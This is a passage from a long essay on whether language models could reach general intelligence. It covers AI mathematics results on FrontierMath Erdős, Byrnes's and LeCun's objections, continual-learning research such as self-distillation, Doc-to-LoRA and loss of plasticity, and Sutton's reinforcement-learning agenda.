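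Around the same time, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* by the research institute Epoch AI. A year later, OpenAI said that performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If so, a low ceiling on mathematical skill looks unlikely. But the people who set problems like those in Tier 4 already know the answers, so such benchmarks can't show that a model has gone beyond human knowledge. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, also had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions.

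Another of Epoch's benchmarks avoids both weaknesses. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose them because a human who settled any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, for $218 and $247, and four other models settled none.

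Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied settings, and the number solved rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run itself. Astra tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each and solved none of them. Progress has been faster since then. Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

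One of Astra's five results disproves a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The powers of two give a set of *n* numbers whose largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any set of *n* numbers with this property can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had reduced the fraction to about 0.22, and Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes if *n* is large enough. The proof uses linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices with special properties and turns them into sets of numbers. While trying to understand it, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

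OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in a single release on 6 October 2026. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 related groups. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. The Free Press Journal adds that some of the most striking claims, including one about the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure, and that people edited the zeta paper to make it readable.

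These two bodies of work were checked very differently. For its own benchmark, Epoch ran each submission through a separate proof checker that the model could not alter, so the proofs are about as certain as proofs get. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of OpenAI's main results have a Lean version. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. The panel of mathematicians it consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. Even a perfect Lean proof shows only that the statement follows from the axioms, not whether the idea was new.

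Experts have to judge whether a result is original, and their early verdicts are mixed. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. But when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, a mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* spoke of "original ingenious ideas". Bloom, who has often criticised the hype about AI and Erdős problems, counts that result among three that mark a turning point. He and Adamczewski also warn that a famous problem may be solved by a small tweak that everybody missed, and that experts can need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

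Byrnes judges how new a piece of mathematics is by how long it takes to learn. He says a mathematician with the right background can take in the unit-distance result quickly, whereas really new mathematics takes years of study. By this test, the models have found new combinations of old ideas. No one has yet reported a language model inventing a theory that experts had to study at length.

That refutes the strong claim that imitation plus a little extra can never go beyond what people have written, but not the weaker claim that language models work within human concepts. But most good human mathematicians also spend their careers combining existing ideas, and nobody says they lack general intelligence. If there is a ceiling, it may lie above what most human experts do. Adamczewski and Bloom's other reservation is more serious. Their benchmark tests whether a model can solve a problem that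 someone else has chosen, and in much of research, finding the right question is harder.

### From "plateau" to chess engines

Results like these count against the prediction that language models would plateau. Byrnes dropped the word "plateau" in a June 2026 note, before most of these results had appeared, and compared language models to chess engines. He wrote that Stockfish 18 easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, but none of them is going to take over the world. Someone could still call this a plateau, he wrote, in the sense that a chess engine would stay at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, but he blamed his own use of the word on sloppy thinking. His revised claim is that language models may or may not keep improving at some things, but will always be bad at others that they would need to transform the world.

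This is a better statement of his view, and it's harder to refute. A new record in mathematics or programming no longer counts against it, because the test can class both with chess. But the comparison is strained. A chess engine can do only one thing, while language models can do a large and growing number of things. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set the record on Epoch's mathematics index, with 170, and scored 164 on its software engineering index, just behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

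The revised claim is testable only if it comes with a list of things that language models will always be bad at. In his replies in July, Byrnes described the missing ability as a certain kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, and said he finds it tricky to turn this into predictions about what future models will or won't do. He is confident that they could not wipe out humanity and then colonise the galaxy, but nobody can use that as a test.

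Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he says that language models will never pass his test of building a billion-dollar company unaided, whatever post-training or surrounding software people add. A model that passed would prove him wrong. His remarks about mathematics suggest an earlier test, whether a language model produces a new theory that takes experts years to absorb. A third test would use a subject with a reliable checker and almost no human literature, perhaps a newly invented formal system. Byrnes says he doesn't recall any demonstration of a language model mastering a subject arbitrarily far from human thought through verifiable rewards alone. Such a demonstration would remove the main support for the claim that imitation sets the limit, but he could still hold that language models can't do work that has no checker.

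### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun has a separate argument that doesn't depend on how much RL can add. He thinks that systems should learn mostly by prediction, but that text is the wrong thing to learn from and predicting it one token at a time is the wrong way to learn. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning by prediction as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing and RL as the cherry. The RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* applies the same comparison to language models, with pretraining as the cake.

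LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and has argued for it in many talks since. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as all the text used to pretrain a large language model, which would take a person more than a hundred thousand years to read. LeCun concludes that most of what a child knows about objects, space and cause comes from watching and acting, and that text leaves it out because everyone already knows it.

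He also doesn't think developers can fix this by applying a language model's training method to video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. A video has far too many possible next frames for that, and most of the differences between them, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree, are unpredictable and unimportant. He wants systems to predict an abstract summary of what happens next and use it to plan.

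His best-known criticism is that errors accumulate. If every token carries a small chance *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model never recovers, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1 in 10,000 and *n* at 100,000, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. If so, models would almost certainly fail at long tasks at any achievable error rate. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported.

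LeCun's formula is the easiest part of his argument to answer, because models do recover from mistakes. RL rewards attempts in which the model notices a mistake and goes back. Astra worked for 16 hours on one of its Erdős proofs, and every step of the final proof was valid. LeCun's defenders can fairly object that Lean repeatedly caught Astra's errors, and that few kinds of work have such a checker. But people also depend on colleagues, instruments and test results to catch their errors.

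The comparison with a child is harder to dismiss, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, while text is a condensed record of what people found worth saying. People who are blind from birth miss almost all the data LeCun counts, yet they can still become writers, lawyers and scientists. He can reply that they still touch things and move around in the physical world, which a language model doesn't. That would be a strong point if AGI had to do physical work such as cooking. For desk work, the physical understanding that language models have picked up from text and images may be enough, and LeCun's argument gives no way to calculate how much is needed.

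## Whether language models can keep learning after training

A language model might still learn after training what it failed to learn during it, as people do when they start a new job. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, reports that researchers often rank continual learning first among the things missing on the path to AGI. Continual learning means acquiring knowledge and skills during use, and keeping them, without losing earlier ones. Arguments about it are often confused because people use "learning on the job" for at least four different things.

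### Four kinds of learning on the job

Through in-context learning, a language model can pick up an unfamiliar notation or a company's way of laying out code from a few examples, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. The same happens with instructions. If a partner at an accounting firm tells a model on Monday that one client wants its invoices in German, the model follows the instruction for the rest of the session, but Tuesday's session starts without it.

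The model can also write a note about the client, and the software puts that note into the context of every later session. The note helps only if the model wrote down the right thing and uses it well.

Periodic fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A firm might save six months of corrected invoices and pay for another round of training on them. The model would then learn from many of the corrections months after they were made, and someone would have to choose and prepare the data.

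Or the model's weights could change as it works, much as an apprentice's brain does. This is closest to what people who expect brain-like AGI have in mind.

### What commercial products do

Commercial assistants rely on context and notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes how the memory features of Claude and ChatGPT summarise past conversations into a profile of the user and insert it at the start of each new one. Coding agents load files of standing instructions when they start. When a long job fills the context, the software has the model summarise hours of work in a few thousand tokens and continue from there. The essay says that no frontier model can update its weights from use, though its author suspects that several laboratories are working on this. *Internalizer* (October 2026) shows the state of public research at the time. It describes a way of writing documents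 into a commercial-scale model's weights, and presents the result as a basis for further work, not a finished model.

Models may be able to learn enough for most jobs by keeping notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay by a writer who has moved towards this view, gives an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model has a context of 1 million tokens and needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of essential notes after each, the notes take 50 days to fill the other half. Longer documentation can stay on disk until the model needs it. By the time the space runs out, the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes and rewrites them more compactly.

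According to the same essay, this doesn't work very well yet. To write a good note, a model has to distinguish what is already in its weights from what it has just learned, and predict how a fresh copy of itself will respond to a few terse lines. Early memory features saved many irrelevant facts, and some models still bring up their notes when they aren't relevant. The essay proposes training this skill directly. After a task, the model would write notes, and fresh copies would use them to attempt both similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, minus a penalty for the length of the notes.

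In a March 2026 post, Byrnes argued that notes can keep a model from losing track of information but can't make up for a failure to build new knowledge. No set of notes, in his view, could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (the company that makes Claude), who had suggested that longer contexts might be enough for what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacentre. Byrnes imagines sealing such a datacentre for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks human geniuses would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but he doesn't believe that language models with long contexts would.

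### Why engineers freeze the weights

A language model could keep learning if developers continued to train it on new material, but ordinary training of this kind tends to destroy old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights can show how new training erases earlier learning. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose it first learns to output 2 for the input (1, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops when each is 1. Next, the network learns to output 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this output, so only the first changes, rising to 3. The network now gives the correct output for (1, 0) but outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would have been correct for both inputs, and training on the two together would have found them, but the second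 round of training did not penalize errors on the first input.

Large networks behave the same way. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* notes that a network which forgets one task while learning another can usually do both if it trains on them together, so the basic cause of forgetting is not a lack of capacity. Developers therefore often add a lot of new data by training a new network from scratch on the old and new data combined. This works, but it can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

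A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which reports experiments that ran far longer than usual. One co-author was Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a leading advocate of systems that learn continually.

Researchers turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, into a long series of small tasks for one network. In each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures from two classes, such as cats and houses, and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks didn't get harder, so any decline had to come from the network. It got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which is far simpler and has no intermediate layers.

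In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 classes of image, then 10, and so on up to 100, and kept practising the old classes throughout. At first, its earlier training made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes, that training began to put it at a disadvantage, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. The group also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. Even in an unchanging environment, the robot improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

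Many units in these networks had become almost always inactive or had come to duplicate one another. Dohare and colleagues fixed this with continual backpropagation, a method that finds the units that contribute least and resets a tiny fraction of them to random starting values. In the 100-class experiment, this meant replacing roughly one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and it entirely removed the loss of learning ability. So the problem isn't inherent to neural networks, and a language model that learns continually could use the same remedy or a better one. The numbers may not carry over to language models, though. The networks were tiny by current standards because the experiments needed thousands of times more computation than a single training run, and Dohare and colleagues say that a similar study of large language models was out of reach.

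### Whether a frozen network can learn to learn

Engineers could avoid both problems if a network with frozen weights could learn in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. Pretraining data contain many records of people learning. Perhaps a model that imitates those people well enough will also imitate their learning.

Byrnes argues in his March post that language models won't achieve "real" continual learning. His standard is an algorithm like AlphaZero or a program that learns Atari games from rewards. These systems have one rule for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing the weights. They start from random weights, get better the longer they run, and discover strategies that nobody has shown them.

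Suppose engineers train a transformer to predict each move a program makes while learning the game Breakout over a million moves. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it keep playing. Byrnes expects it to copy the program's play at the skill levels it was trained on, but he doesn't expect it to keep improving for another 10 million moves until it does things the program never did.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator of a learning program would keep learning as the program does. If it could consider every possible computer program, it would eventually find that the learning program itself best explains the learner's moves, and would run it. A transformer, however, can consider only what its own layers can compute. Training sets its weights to match the learner's behaviour as closely as possible. Those weights are then frozen, so the transformer must reproduce the effect of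 millions of changes to another network's weights in its activations alone. Byrnes says the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, and a system that did so would no longer be relying on imitation.

By analogy, he thinks a language model can imitate a man named Joe as he is today. It can also imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because there is plenty of writing by people who know category theory. But it can't imitate the learning itself well enough to imitate Joe spending years developing a subject that doesn't exist yet.

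Some researchers claim to have done what Byrnes says is impossible, by training transformers on the learning histories of reinforcement learning agents. He dismisses this work because it doesn't show whether the transformer learned how to learn or just picked up a strategy from the agent it was trained on. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a game's final opponent, and then does it in two, has learned the friend's trick. A fair test would cut off the agent's recorded history before it reached its best play, then check whether the transformer went on to surpass the recorded play. One reader thought a published graph showed this, but withdrew the claim after Byrnes questioned him.

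Another reader trained a small recurrent network, which passes a summary of its past from step to step, to imitate a simple method for choosing between slot machines. The network was trained on 50 steps and kept learning sensibly through the 100th. This is a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim, but a very small one. Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few steps of learning. He thinks a recurrent network with a billion-number memory could in principle imitate an entire learning algorithm, but that training would never find that solution in practice.

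Several replies said Byrnes was wrong to blame imitation learning. They argued that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many learning steps it can carry out in sequence, whether it is trained by imitation or by reward. Byrnes said that he also holds this broader view, and that reinforcement learning wouldn't teach a frozen model to learn either.

### The linear algebra example

Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. A language model is trained on data that excludes linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that depends on it, and is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or take the subject further.

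His reason is that the books explain the concepts in terms of one another. A sentence about row operations on a matrix means nothing to someone who doesn't know what a matrix is. A student overcomes this over weeks because her brain changes as she reads, and she understands more of a page each time she returns to it. The model processes every token with the same weights, so reading further doesn't help it understand the books.

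According to Byrnes, writing notes doesn't help a language model keep learning, because the notes only add text to its context. If a student could send her course notes back in time to herself before the course, her earlier self would still need weeks of study to learn the material.

The technical core of the argument is serial depth. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, for the current token and for earlier ones. The model can compute different ideas at different tokens at the same time, but it has to compute ideas that depend on each other in order. If building one new concept out of simpler ones takes ten layers, a 100-layer model can build a chain of ten concepts in one forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces a token. Byrnes's conclusion depends on how many layers a concept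 takes, which nobody knows and which might be one or fifty.

One commenter, who agreed that current models would fail the test, argued that writing tokens removes the limit. When a model writes a token, the output of its top layer becomes input to its bottom layer, so 1,000 tokens from a 100-layer model allow up to 100,000 sequential steps. Reasoning models already use this. A model that had worked out what a matrix is could write a clear explanation. When it later processed that explanation, its early layers could form a useful representation of the concept almost at once, leaving the later layers to work on the next idea.

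However, a model must write out whatever it has understood as ordinary text, which limits how much it can pass on. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while the activations that produced it contain thousands of numbers. Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain the best explanations people have written, and that no text could explain eigenvectors, one of the more advanced ideas in linear algebra, within a single forward pass to a model that has never encountered matrices.

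In a final reply, the commenter still found such a text plausible for a near-future model, though less so than before. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, make several attempts, and notice when it hadn't understood and look elsewhere. The process might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. The commenter added that automating AI research may not require learning that deep, because statistics, machine learning and computer science already have well-developed concepts that models have already learned, and much of the remaining work consists of applying them.

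The two did not reach agreement. Another reader found Byrnes convincing, but asked whether giving the first layer access to the previous token's last layer would change the answer.

Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes's indirect evidence is that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models do worse on unusual private codebases than on familiar kinds of tasks. Both observations fit his view, but they could also arise because more knowledge is always useful and unusual codebases are hard for everyone.

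The reply about AI research matters more for deciding which route comes first. If it is right, language models could fail the linear algebra test and still do most of the work of building their successors. But the commenter assumed that the field's present concepts will be enough, and the reply fails if AGI requires an idea as new as linear algebra once was.

### Methods that change the weights

Byrnes's argument applies only to networks whose weights are frozen. He accepts that a system with code for updating its weights would be a genuine continual learning algorithm, and several groups have built such systems for language models.

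Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used a model as its own teacher. One copy, the teacher, gets a question *x* together with an expert's answer *c*. The other copy, the student, gets only the question and writes its own answer *y*. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average of

log [ *p*(*y* given *x*) / *p*(*y* given *x* and *c*) ]

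where the student supplies the top probability and the teacher the bottom one. The average reaches zero when the student behaves as though it had seen the expert's answer. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model reproduce the expert's words, which may be very unlike its own. Here the model practises on answers it wrote itself, so the weights need to move less and old abilities suffer less.

The group tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. After self-distillation, the model got every detail right in 89% of its answers, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9% after continued pretraining on the articles. The original model scored 91% when it had the right article in its context. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, such as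 which countries needed international aid in 2025, self-distillation scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%.

The group then trained one model on science questions, using software tools and medical reasoning, one after the other. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill faded as soon as training moved on. Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times the computation and takes four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and Shenfeld and colleagues say it still causes some loss of earlier abilities. The method also couldn't easily turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first.

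*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of these results. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrites old solution paths that conflict with the new ones, while self-distillation, under the assumptions of the proof, leaves them usable. *iSDFT* (2026) shows that the original method trains the student to match the teacher fully, which favours new learning as strongly as possible, and suggests stopping partway. A related method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) balanced gains and forgetting better than GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, when learning a programming benchmark.

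All of these run a training process for each new body of material. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, wanted a faster method. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), they trained a second network that takes in a document and outputs a small change to a language model's weights in one step. The change is a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product the software adds to a much larger weight matrix. The language model's own 2 billion weights stay frozen.

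On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with an adapter and no passage reached 82.5% of the score it got when given the passage. Making the adapter took less than a second, while training one conventionally took over 100 seconds. In a simpler test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The adapter let the model recall the number almost perfectly for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the model's normal limit. Accuracy gradually fell for longer texts. The adapters may also make the model treat every later question as if it were about the document.

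*Internalizer* applied the same approach to a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter made from a document it had never seen, and nothing in its context, the model's top guess for each next token of that document was right 84.9% of the time. The unadapted model already got about 63% right, since much of any text is predictable. The test measures recitation, and *Internalizer* leaves testing whether adapters help with real tasks to later work.

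Test-time training is closer to pretraining. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the model updates its weights as it reads its input, using the same procedure as in pretraining. Earlier attempts worked poorly because engineers had trained the starting weights to predict well immediately rather than to be a good starting point for further learning. Tandon and colleagues fixed this with an inner loop that updates the weights on a text and an outer loop that adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts well after those updates.

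In models of 3 billion weights, this method kept pace with a standard transformer as texts grew to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at that length. It updates only one kind of layer, in the last quarter of the network, and each updated block also has a fixed layer to protect what the model learned in pretraining. But each new text starts from the same weights, so the model doesn't accumulate knowledge from one text to the next. In these experiments, the method is mainly a faster way to handle long texts, rather than a form of lifelong learning. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) argues that updating weights is useful even when context is plentiful, because models often fail to use information that is plainly in their input.

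Google researchers have tried to make learning last by redesigning the network. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form new ones. One part of a transformer adapts instantly to each token but loses what it learned when the context ends, and the rest doesn't change after training. The researchers propose adding layers that update at different speeds, so that the faster ones catch new information and the slower ones absorb what lasts. They took the idea from the brain, which stabilises memories soon after an event and reorganises them later, partly during sleep.

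According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, researchers put layers that update at different speeds into Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, and had it learn to translate two little-documented languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. With standard in-context learning, the model lost much of its Manchu after learning Kalamang, but with layers updating at three speeds, it recovered nearly all of what it had lost. Standard transformers were still better than the full version of the new design at recalling details from short contexts, and the largest model the group trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights.

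MIT's SEAL (self-adapting language models) addresses a different part of the problem by having the model select the data for its own updates. A system that learned on the job would need to do something similar, since most of what happens in a working day isn't worth remembering.

Letting a language model learn separately for each customer would also make it more expensive to run. Companies keep costs down by running many customers' requests through one shared set of weights at the same time, and that saving would shrink or disappear if every customer's copy learned different things. Small adapters reduce the problem, and firms might pay for a private model that knew their business, but a design in which almost all the weights can change for each user, as in the full version of nested learning, would be expensive to offer to the public.

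### Whether the updates could build on each other

A reader of Byrnes's post offered *Doc-to-LoRA* as evidence that language models were catching up with human learning, and Byrnes replied that it wasn't what he meant. The method has a limitation that matters for his textbook example. Its adapter imitates a model that has the document in its context, just as self-distillation imitates a model that has seen an expert's answer. A model that can't make sense of a linear algebra textbook in its context therefore can't learn the subject this way. Shenfeld and colleagues found this dependence on the model's existing ability when they tested self-distillation. On science questions, a 3-billion-weight model learned less from self-distillation than from ordinary fine-tuning, but self-distillation did better by 4 points at 7 billion weights and by 7 points at 14 billion.

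But a system could alternate between reading and updating, taking in as much of chapter one as a single pass allows, training that into its weights, and starting chapter two already familiar with matrices. Each round would have all the layers available, so the limit on serial depth would no longer apply to the subject as a whole. The student does much the same over her weeks of study. A commenter suggested a version of this to Byrnes, who said that such a system might or might not exist and that his post didn't cover it.

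Byrnes thinks a closed group of language models could not invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader asked why, he declined to argue and said time would tell. One serious difficulty is that self-distillation trains a model to agree with whatever it concluded after reading, including its mistakes. A proof checker can catch mistakes in mathematics, but Byrnes observes that people did mathematics for centuries without one.

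The other difficulty is continuing to learn over many updates. Shenfeld and colleagues taught three skills in a row, and the Google group taught two languages, but learning over a whole career would take thousands of updates. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, some networks did well on the first two tasks but eventually did worse than a linear network.

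## Learning from reward and planning with a learned model

Richard Sutton, who took part in the experiments on networks that gradually stop learning, thinks the field made a larger mistake when it began training AI on human writing instead of on the results of the AI's own actions. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wants to build an agent that learns from reward, never stops learning and plans with a world model. If it reached AGI, it would count as brain-like, even though Sutton takes inspiration from animals without trying to copy their brains.

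### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped until computers got cheaper and a more general method that could use the extra computation overtook it. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to write human understanding of the game into their programs. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained facts about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought search and learning were the only methods that seemed able to use any amount of computation.

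People who expect language models to reach AGI often quote this essay in their favour, because engineers build almost no grammar or general knowledge into a transformer and it improves with scale. Sutton is less sure that the essay supports their view. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and a former student, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. He said they use enormous computation, but to absorb human knowledge from the internet, which is finite.

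The history Sutton describes doesn't show which of these readings is right. The human knowledge that worked less well in chess and speech recognition consisted of rules that researchers wrote by hand. A language model learns from data, as Sutton recommends, but the data come from people, and he warns against relying on human knowledge.

### More experience, or no pretraining

Sutton argues that AI systems will get more and more of their ability from their own experience and that experience will replace pretraining on text. These are separate claims, though they are easy to confuse.

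Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue mainly for the milder claim. David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, led the work on AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton object to rewards that depend on a person judging an action before anyone has seen its results. An expert who rates cake recipes by reading them can only reward those they already appreciate, so the system can't discover a better one that looks odd on paper. If someone bakes the cake and reports whether it tasted good, the reward reflects what happened, and Silver and Sutton call it grounded. Similarly, they argue that a system that learned to reason by copying people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people got past such ideas only by testing them against the world.

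Learning from reward and planning with a learned model doesn't require giving up pretraining. Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs and combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million of its own. Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, and they allow an agent to use a language model's computations when it plans. Many people in the language-model camp would agree.

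Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model sensible first attempts, which experience can then improve. Sutton rejected this, saying that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about something the agent can check. A language model, he argued, learns what a person would say next, but in ordinary use it gets no feedback on whether saying that was right. Patel pointed out that developers had already given models the goal of solving mathematics problems, with great success. Sutton accepted that a model could have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is closer to planning because the consequences of each step follow from known rules, whereas in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions.

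That concession matters more than Sutton acknowledged. His objection works against a model that has only been pretrained, but developers now also train models on whether their code runs and passes its tests, and a crash is a consequence the model didn't choose. Sutton could correctly reply that software is a very small and unusually orderly part of the world, but he would then be arguing about how far such training can spread, not whether a language model is a possible place to start.

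His other reason is historical. Researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add learning later, but he says that in practice they become attached to that knowledge and lose to people who never used it. By 2026 his position sounded milder. Khurram Javed, his former student and now his business partner, told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the system kept learning afterwards. But Javed did not think they could add this ability to a finished model. The algorithms he has in mind learn how quickly each weight should change while they learn everything else, so he would train a new foundation model with them from the start.

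Sutton also expects pretraining to become unnecessary because engineers can copy a digital agent that has already learned about the world and let the copies continue from there, whereas every child has to start from the beginning. He thinks this will save far more effort than learning from people does. He may well be right, but someone has to build the first capable agent before anyone can copy it, so the argument applies mainly to what happens after AGI arrives and gives little evidence about which kind will arrive first.

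### One decision, step by step

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes an agent with four parts. Perception condenses what the agent has sensed so far into a summary of its current situation, called the state, and a policy picks an action. The other two parts are a value function and a world model.

Suppose a delivery robot at a junction can take a canal path or a main road. It loses one point for every minute the delivery takes, and for simplicity γ is 1, so later minutes count as much as earlier ones.

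1. The world model predicts that the path will take 5 minutes and lead to a bridge, and that the road will take 8 minutes and lead to a square.
2. The value function puts the bridge at −10, meaning ten more minutes from there, and the square at −8. The path therefore scores −5 − 10 = −15, and the road scores −8 − 8 = −16.
3. The robot takes the path, which has the higher score.
4. The path turns out to be muddy and takes 9 minutes. The robot moves its prediction for the path halfway towards the truth, from 5 minutes to 7. It had valued the junction at −15, so the prediction error is −9 − 10 + 15 = −4, the kind of signal that some dopamine neurons seem to carry, and the value of the junction moves halfway, to −17.

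At the next delivery the path scores −7 − 10 = −17 and the road still scores −16, so the robot takes the road.

A robot with no world model could have done this by keeping a running score for each turning. The model helps when something changes elsewhere. Suppose the robot reaches the bridge from another direction, finds it closed, and lowers the bridge's value to −30. With a world model, it can work out while parked that the canal path now scores −37, whereas without one it would have to go down the path again before its score for that turning changed. Sutton and his co-authors want an agent to do this planning constantly in the background, while its policy handles whatever needs an immediate response.

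A robot can plan a delivery by predicting one turning at a time, but predicting each leg movement would be impractical for planning a flight to another city. For longer plans, the *Alberta Plan* uses options. An option, such as "go to the airport", is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. The agent learns where each option tends to end and how much reward it collects on the way, then plans with options as if they were single actions. It also has to invent its own options and discard those that never help, which Oak, the architecture in the eleventh of the plan's twelve steps, is meant to do.

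Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to learn perception, or how to plan effectively and generally with approximate models. They intended their plan to cover five to ten years. Four years later, Sutton called its second step, continual learning in deep networks, almost the most important because it would make everything else possible, and he hoped to achieve it in the next couple of years.

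### What systems have learned from nothing

AlphaZero had a simpler task than the delivery robot because it was given the rules, so it never had to learn what a move would do. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero overtook the Stockfish of that time at chess after four hours of training. It trained that fast because 5,000 specialised chips were playing games at once. The full nine-hour run used 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

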